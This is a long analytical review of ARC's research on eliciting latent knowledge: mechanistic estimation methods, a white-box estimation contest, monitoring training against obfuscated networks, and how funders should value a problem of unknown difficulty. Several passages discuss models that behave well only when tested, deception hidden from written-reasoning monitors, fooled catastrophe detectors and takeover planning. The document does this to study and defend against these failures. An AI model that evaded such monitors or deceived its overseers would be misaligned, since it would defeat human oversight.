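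The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that its estimates come from the network's structure and not from an assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1, a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>. That answer is odd by the standards of ordinary statistics, but it is sensible for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

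The basic version is only that a good explanation exists. A more useful version is that an algorithm can find one while the network trains, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. ARC has therefore relaxed the 2021 report's limit on computation as well.

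### A reply to Matolcsi

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi's posts and said that ARC's answers were now bolder and easier to prove wrong.

In this account, ARC largely no longer had to decide what was worth explaining, such as whether the search should discover gravity, because it now wanted to explain everything the network had learned. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, good enough to answer typical questions about the network. The explanation could leave out the countless random details, because the estimator could compute those given more time.

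ARC had also changed which facts it would accept without explanation. In 2025 it might have accepted the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact about a chess-playing model. That was alarming, because the model's honesty could then be a brute fact too. By 2026 ARC wanted to calculate how much losing the queen would reduce the model's chances of winning, more accurately than by playing out many games. It would accept only facts about the outside world as given, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but a rule that the model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself.

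This answers the objection about what to explain, at least in theory. For empirical regularities, it is more of a promise than an answer, because separating facts about the world from the model's own reasoning was not ARC's main focus, and the researcher expected to test the idea only after ARC could explain networks in purely computational settings. The researcher also conceded that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, but did not address the false alarms.

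### What ARC has solved

ARC can now report results that outsiders can check. The table shows the main problems on which ARC has tried to compete with sampling.

| What the estimator has to find | Has anything been trained? | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that a random direction lies on the right side of many random planes | No | Solved |
| The share of true/false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula | No | Solved |
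| The permanent, a quantity like the determinant, of a random grid of 1s and −1s | No | Solved |
| The average output of a wide network with random weights | No | Beats sampling, but breaks down in deep networks |
| The average output of a network with one very wide hidden layer | Only the last layer | Substantial progress by late 2025 |
| The accuracy of tiny networks trained on simple tasks | Yes | Unsolved |

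The first three come from one family of methods, which Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. They point out that none of these problems has learned parameters, so there is nothing to explain.

The method for random networks is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics such as means, variances and covariances, along with similar measures for three or more variables. The inputs follow a known distribution, so their cumulants are easy to write down. The algorithm uses them to estimate the first layer's cumulants, then works layer by layer until it has estimated the mean of the output. Tracking more cumulants takes longer and is usually more accurate. For wide networks, this method beats sampling in theory and in practice, without running the network. Jacob Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation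 for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate with each step of training, which he expects to be much more difficult.

The last row of the table shows how far the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still is from its goal. ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks, because nobody had fully explained them. Each network has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while frontier models have trillions. In the comments on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), an ARC researcher wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

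In December 2026 ARC also reported a failure, which was more useful than the ones from 2021. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. With *n* random samples, the expected squared error is proportional to 1/*n*, so its sum over all *n* grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The conjecture required an estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. The researchers found such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas, but an internal OpenAI model disproved the general conjecture with a counterexample.

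The result doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires estimators that match sampling. ARC never got a result this clear on ELK itself, but its conjecture here was precise enough for someone to settle.

### Opening the problem to outsiders

A precise goal also let ARC run a contest in which a computer scores entries by their error. For its 2022 prize, ARC's own staff had to judge each proposal. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited anyone to write a program that estimates a random network's average output from its weights, within a fixed budget of computation. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

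The results of the first full phase, which had $50,000 in prizes, didn't support this. Its networks were 32 layers deep and 256 units wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks half as deep and four times as wide for the next phase, partly to help methods like ARC's compete.

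In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, a contestant who came 133rd out of 311, explains that one team took the standard formula method and replaced every approximation in it with the exact value. This version would still have finished only about fifth. The strongest published entries instead chose test inputs spread as evenly as possible over all directions. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), by the same contestant, describes a new mechanistic method that cut the error by 77% compared with a version of ARC's. Its error was still almost eight times that of a carefully designed sampling method on the same networks.

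None of this refutes the matching sampling principle, which compares the best possible estimator with plain random sampling. Contestants used much better sampling methods, and nobody knows how well the best mechanistic method would score. ARC's own methods were also known to perform poorly on deep networks. But ARC's preferred kind of method lost on random networks, which ARC regards as the easy case.

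What matters most for tractability is that anyone could see that it lost. Hundreds of people worked on the problem over a few weeks, built on one another's methods, and proved limits on some of them. The new problem evidently makes better use of extra people than the 2022 prize did.

### Networks that nobody can read

An explanation might exist and still be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program's code without changing what the program does, is possible. As Michael Winer of ARC describes it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody with a realistic amount of computation could learn anything from the scrambled code beyond the program's output for each input. A neural network is also a program, so if someone scrambled its weights in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, and any worst-case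 method that relied on studying it would fail.

ARC's answer is to monitor training. Gradient descent builds a network gradually, so an algorithm could record each new structure as it appears, before it can be obscured. Winer thinks this monitoring is necessary for probes that an adversarial model can't fool. In 2022 ARC had argued that it should be possible to explain a network's behaviour from its weights, without referring to how it was trained. That may still be true in principle, but obfuscation might prevent anyone from ever finding the explanation that way.

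The answer has a practical drawback. Matolcsi imagined ARC taking its finished method to a company that was still training a model it had built years before. Nobody would have recorded the structures as they formed, so ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

It is also still mostly an idea. Winer says ARC has no complete way to describe the structure in a network or to use it once found, and doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example. He considers good toy examples the next big step, and says continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

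### Is the new problem still ELK?

ARC has a good case that the reframing helped. *Competing with sampling* says that in 2025 the organisation made faster conceptual and theoretical progress than at any time since its author first worked there in 2022, and credits most of this to the more concrete goal. This is ARC's assessment of its own work, and the post also advertises jobs. Better AI tools may account for some of the later progress, since contestants relied on them heavily and one such tool disproved ARC's stronger conjecture. Still, the published algorithms, the contest and the disproof are all things that the original ELK problem never produced. Winer adds that ARC can now assign different kinds of network to academics who already know them well.

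Whether this is progress on ELK is much less clear. Suppose ARC succeeded completely, and the vault's owner could calculate the exact chance that a catastrophe detector would go off. If the detector judged by the footage, a perfect photograph of the diamond would fool it. The estimator would correctly report that the detector was very unlikely to go off, even though the diamond was gone. The exact estimate would repeat the human simulator's mistake. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the detector, but treats this as a separate issue and leaves it mostly out of scope.

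Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to address that issue. Winer now lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He also thinks ARC has neglected the question of what to align an AI to. Part of that question is how to distinguish an AI that makes the world better from one that makes its user think it does. This is close to the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator.

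Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all, so he sees little point in perfecting ways to use them first. He describes the plan as two bets. He is confident of the first, that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, but thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months.

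If both bets pay off, a developer could ask how likely an investigation is to find something badly wrong, and the estimated probability should jump when a model starts planning a takeover. The ARC researcher in the comments on Christiano's essay admits that this wouldn't work if the takeover left nothing for investigators to notice. Researchers would then have to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in the observations, which was the idea behind the 2022 approach. The ARC researcher has some thoughts about why that should work, but says they are far from a complete explanation.

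So far, ARC has replaced ELK with a more tractable problem that may turn out to be part of it. Theorists made measurable progress once they had a benchmark, which shows that some of the trouble came from the framing. But neither framing has produced a way to tell whether the diamond is really there, and ARC is making progress partly because it has postponed that problem. If mechanistic anomaly detection turns out to be the right route to ELK, the work on explanations will have been necessary preparation. Otherwise, ARC will have a powerful way to predict what networks do, but someone will still have to work out how to elicit their latent knowledge.

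Researchers could begin to find out which it is without a frontier model. One toy problem that ARC proposed in 2022 uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and two sensors report when a particular cell is on. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed through both. In the test, two separate gliders sometimes produce the same readings by coincidence. ARC expected that it would be easy to train a classifier to tell the cases apart, but not to do so by explaining the network that predicts the sensors. If the explanation alone could distinguish one glider from two, that would be the first real evidence that solving ARC's new problem would help with the old one.

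## How much should difficulty reduce investment?

A funder deciding whether to pay for more work on ELK faces much the same choice as ARC, which moved to a problem where it expected faster progress. The usual formula for such choices multiplies three ratios (importance, tractability and neglectedness) to give the good done per extra person. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes tractability as the fraction of a problem we would expect to solve by doubling the resources.

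Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people work on problem A and a thousand work on problem B. Doubling the number of people would solve 5% of A or 20% of B, so B is four times as tractable. But each extra person would solve 0.5% of A on average, and only 0.02% of B. If the two problems are equally important, the next person would do 25 times as much good working on A, even though it is harder.

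Tractability may also vary less than the other two factors. The 2022 essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. The essay argues that few problems are that intractable, and that a thousandfold effort would probably have a much better than 10% chance of solving even the Riemann hypothesis.

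It makes exceptions for problems that may have no solution even in theory and problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. Teleportation is both. Empirical ELK has never been as close to this as worst-case ELK was at the end of 2021, when Christiano and colleagues had defeated every strategy they could think of. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* adds that people may be able to work on only a small part of a huge problem today, in which case doubling the investment solves almost nothing. For ELK, the inaccessible part might be knowledge in kinds of model that nobody has built yet.

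### A problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how difficult ELK is, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt, who devised the three ratios, suggested a way to handle such problems in 2014. He assumes that a problem has a threshold, *D*. Until people have spent *D* on it they have no solution, and then they have a complete one. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of *D* can treat every doubling within some plausible range as equally likely to contain it. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is

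```
log(z/x) / log(y/x)
```

To apply this to ELK, again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that no solution exists. If one does exist, finding it takes between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, with every doubling equally likely. Suppose also that researchers have already spent 100 researcher-years without success.

The range spans three tenfold steps, and researchers have covered one. At the start, there was a 50% chance that the problem was impossible and a 33% chance that it was possible but would take more than 100 years, so there was an 83% chance of reaching this point without a solution. The chance that a solution exists is now 33/83, or 40%. The chance of finding it in the next doubling, from 100 to 200 years, was 5% at the start and is now 5/83, or 6%.

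| Fruitless researcher-years | Chance that a solution exists | Chance that doubling total effort finds it | Chance that the next single year finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 6.0% | 1 in 1,150 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 7.5% | 1 in 9,200 |

After 1,000 fruitless years, a solution is less likely to exist than after 100, but doubling the effort is slightly more likely to find one, because any remaining solution must take between 1,000 and 10,000 years. However, doubling now takes another 1,000 years instead of another 100, so the next single year is worth about an eighth as much as it was after 100 years.

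In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt connects this model to the three factors. The chance of success from one more unit of effort is *k*/*z*, where *z* is the effort so far and *k* = *p*/ln(*y*/*z*). Here *p* is the chance of succeeding by the time effort reaches *y*. He identifies *k* with tractability and 1/*z* with neglectedness. Between the two rows of the table, *k* rises by a quarter while 1/*z* falls tenfold, so nearly all the change in value comes from how much work people have already done.

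He applies a similar formula to nuclear fusion. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. On these guesses, each extra dollar would return about $22, even though fusion is among the hardest engineering problems.

### Which assumptions matter

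The result of the ELK example depends much more on some assumptions than on others. This table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, starting from 100 fruitless years.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance that doubling the effort produces a recognised solution |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| The solution could take up to 1,000,000 researcher-years | 3.3% |
| The chance that a solution exists starts at 10% instead of 50% | 1.0% |
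| Researchers would recognise a working method only half the time | 2.7% |

Making the upper limit a hundred times higher doesn't even halve the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt notes that the model is generally insensitive to this limit, which enters only through a logarithm, so even a very bad guess about it seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. Doubt about whether a solution exists reduces the chance of success far more. Someone who shares Christiano's even odds on worst-case ELK will therefore reach a very different budget from someone who thinks it almost certainly impossible, even if they agree about how hard a solution would be to find.

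The last row is particularly relevant to ELK because Cotton-Barratt's calculation assumes that people would recognise success, and without labels for what a model believes, they might not. If they would recognise a working method only half the time, there is a 9% chance that somebody has already found one and nobody knows. Applying a reliable test to the existing methods would then be about three times as likely to produce a solution as spending another 100 years inventing new ones.

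The model also assumes that a partial solution is worth nothing. That suits the worst-case problem reasonably well, but empirical ELK looks more like a field of many separate problems. In an example from another of Cotton-Barratt's essays, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them at once. They solve 16 with 200 units of effort, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. The returns diminish, but more funding still solves more problems. The example doesn't apply if one problem is worth much more than all the others. Telling a direct translator from a human simulator could be such a problem. If it is, the all-or-nothing model is the better guide even for empirical ELK.

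### What a failure says about the next attempt

A simple count of researcher-years treats all failures alike. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who can't tell whether an attempt failed because the approach was wrong or because the problem is hard.

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and someone works on it for a year without success (these numbers are also invented). If the problem is easy, a sound approach would have succeeded within the year 90% of the time, so the chance that this one is sound falls to 9%. If the problem is hard, a sound approach would have succeeded only 10% of the time, so the chance falls only to 47%. If several other approaches then fail too, the solver becomes more confident that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the original approach.

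Wu proves that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and revisiting old ones, whereas it never returns to an abandoned approach if the difficulty is known. For ELK, the penalty on computation time would be a natural approach to revisit, since Christiano and colleagues found the counterexample to it much less convincing than the earlier ones. Wu's model fits ELK imperfectly because it assumes that the solver recognises a breakthrough and that approaches succeed or fail independently, but the entrants for ARC's 2022 prize kept arriving at the same few ideas.

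Wu also considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve the problem. The entrepreneur tends to stay with each approach too long, and the investor's best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. Nearly the opposite happens to Wentworth's imaginary newcomer, who correctly gives up on ELK after a few months and has nothing to show a funder.

### The case for spending little

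People who can work on ELK can usually work on other safety problems, and there aren't many of them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of technical areas of AI reliability and security from 1 to 5. The tractability rating measured how strongly the specialists agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. ELK was among eight areas that came out as highly important but not tractable at that level of funding.

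The survey is thin evidence about any one area, because the specialists made 546 assessments across 105 areas, or about five per area. The specialists also answered a question about a fixed sum, not about whether the money would be well spent. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $10 million buys 50 researcher-years, which in the worked case above gives a 3.5% chance of finding the solution. A specialist could fairly call this intractable and a funder could still think it a good bet. O'Brien and colleagues say the eight areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, although the large programmes in their summary of recommendations are for security infrastructure, with no mention of ELK.

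A second reason to spend little is that cheaper substitutes may be good enough for now. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. As long as they need to do this for complicated plans, an overseer can read the reasoning for signs of deception. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on keeping that reasoning readable.

This works only for what the model writes down. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals, warns that even faithful written reasoning may leave out much of a model's thinking, because a good deal of it can happen inside the network. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* makes a similar objection to all monitoring from the outside and calls for significantly more investment in tools that use a model's internals. The paper comes from FAR.AI, which does such research itself, but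 the objection is sound, because the vault's predictor can forecast footage without writing anything about the photograph on the lens.

Someone might also find a way to avoid the need to solve ELK, as Bengio and colleagues hope to do with their predictor. If they are right, ELK becomes less important, which lowers its value in the formula, as intractability would. Researchers haven't yet confirmed the assumptions behind the predictor, which is a reason to test them before cutting much else.

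### The case for spending more

Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on ELK. Indirect evidence in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) suggests that there are few. It puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. It estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models by adjusting their outputs, but only 10 to 50 on making models forget dangerous knowledge. By its own account, the review mostly captures work that people can already write a paper on, so it may miss theorists. Including everyone who builds lie detectors could easily make the count ten times larger, which would also change the estimated value of one more researcher.

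ELK will also take time to put into practice. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects a method that looks good on paper to need much more work, because people will have to write and debug code, collect data and deal with the ways real training differs from the theory. They will also have to find out whether the method makes training 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. If developers can rely on readable reasoning for another three years and a working method takes five, starting now would leave them with neither for two years.

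Even a failed attempt to solve ELK could be worth funding. Christiano compares worst-case alignment to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He thinks alignment would be worth working on even if it were that hard. Theorists haven't settled P versus NP, but they have learned why whole families of arguments can't settle it, and Christiano calls results like these "consolation prizes". ELK research has produced at least two. Friedl and colleagues showed that correct feedback alone can't guarantee honesty, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that consistency doesn't single out knowledge. Developers who had planned to rely on correct feedback alone or on consistency now have a good reason not to.

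The experiments also produce partial methods, which have some value even if the worst-case problem is never solved. A tool that uncovers a fifth of a model's secrets helps an auditor, provided the auditor doesn't assume a model has no secrets when the tool finds none.

### What funders have chosen

Funders' stated reasons for caution are more about feedback than about difficulty. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed 21 research areas and set a high bar for three of them. Two were conceptual work on AI risk and more transparent kinds of neural network. It said that each had exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The third was entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence, where applicants had to show that their central problems were tractable and offered some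 chance of real-world feedback. ELK isn't named in any of the three, but worst-case theory has the same features as the first two.

In the same call, the funder was keen on much of empirical ELK, especially probes that track whether statements are true, though it noted that such methods had yet to prove useful for realistic oversight. It also listed estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is close to ARC's current goal, as a favourite topic for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. So the funder was willing to pay for difficult theory when someone could check the results.

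Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, took a staged approach in 2026. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour, which it defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. The methods must outperform those that don't use the model's internals, and Schmidt Sciences may invest much more if it sees signs of meaningful progress. This is a sensible way to fund a problem of unknown difficulty, as long as the signs of progress are reliable. But the definition requires someone to establish what the model represents as true, which is difficult without labels.

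Google DeepMind seems to have applied a similar standard to its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which some elicitation methods use. Arb Research lists a 2025 report from DeepMind's interpretability team titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

Some public money goes to the less measurable side. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British government research agency ARIA, lists a project on formalising and mitigating the ELK problem. The project is one of 15 with budgets of up to £500,000, and is led by Francis Rhys Ward, who co-wrote the impossibility paper. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for work that turns conceptual problems in alignment into measurable tasks, including tests of behaviour that people can't efficiently oversee. Better tests would give ELK experimenters a clearer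 goal and funders a way to judge proposals.

### What AI researchers change

The 2022 essay used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a really difficult problem, but it is no longer open. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

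Systems like this could make work on the precisely stated parts of ELK theory much cheaper. In the worked case, raising total effort from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years gives a 20% chance of finding a solution. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 gives a 40% chance, and further effort would not increase that. Few funders would pay people to do the additional 9,900 years of work, but they might pay for AI systems to do the equivalent.

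AI tools already help researchers working on problems close to ELK. An OpenAI model settled one of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) conjectures, and contestants in ARC's estimation challenge relied heavily on AI tools. There is also more work suited to these tools. Winer, writing for ARC, says that until recently nobody knew how to approach estimating a network's behaviour on real data, rather than on inputs from a known distribution, but that the problem is now a series of bounded technical questions that ARC hasn't got around to.

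Lean checked Claude's proof, so nobody had to trust Claude to accept it. ELK has no formal statement for Lean to check against. AI systems could play the builder and the breaker and produce thousands of proposals and counterexamples, but somebody would still have to judge which counterexamples were plausible. If people judged them, they would soon become the bottleneck. If working out what to prove takes half the time on a theoretical project, even instant proofs would only double its speed. If an AI judged the counterexamples, people would be trusting its informal opinion about how to make AI systems honest.

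Proofs that AI can produce quickly might still help with the unclear part of the problem. Winer reports that ARC's progress on concrete problems brought more philosophical clarity, which led to more technical progress. An AI that refutes a badly chosen conjecture within a day saves researchers months of work on it. But mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of ARC's plan closest to ELK, still lacks a precise statement for an AI to prove or refute.

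Experiments face a different limit, which is that AI systems can't easily supply the missing labels. They already write test questions, grade answers and act as auditors in several studies of hidden knowledge, and they could plant facts in thousands of models instead of dozens. A stronger AI might be able to say what a weaker one believed about tampering that no person can detect, but people would first need a reason to believe the stronger AI, and finding one is the original problem.

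Falling costs are also an argument for waiting. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with saving it for the same research a year later. Spending now adds a small chance of having the solution a year sooner. Waiting earns interest, and he notes that changes in the cost of research should also count. In the worked case, after 100 years without success, one more researcher-year has a 1 in 1,150 chance of finding the solution. If it costs $200,000 and interest is 3%, paying for it now is worthwhile if having the solution a year sooner is worth more than about $7 million. If the cost of the research will halve within the year, waiting saves 53 cents on the dollar, and that threshold rises to about $120 million.

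That is a much higher bar, but a solution could clear it. O'Brien and colleagues count an AI accident as severe if it costs $10 billion, so lowering the chance of one such accident by 1.2 percentage points during the extra year would be enough. The case for waiting is also weaker for work that AI isn't making cheaper. If people still need as long as before to state the problem and build tests, postponing that work saves only the 3% interest, and it leaves AI systems with fewer well-posed questions to work on once those systems become cheap.
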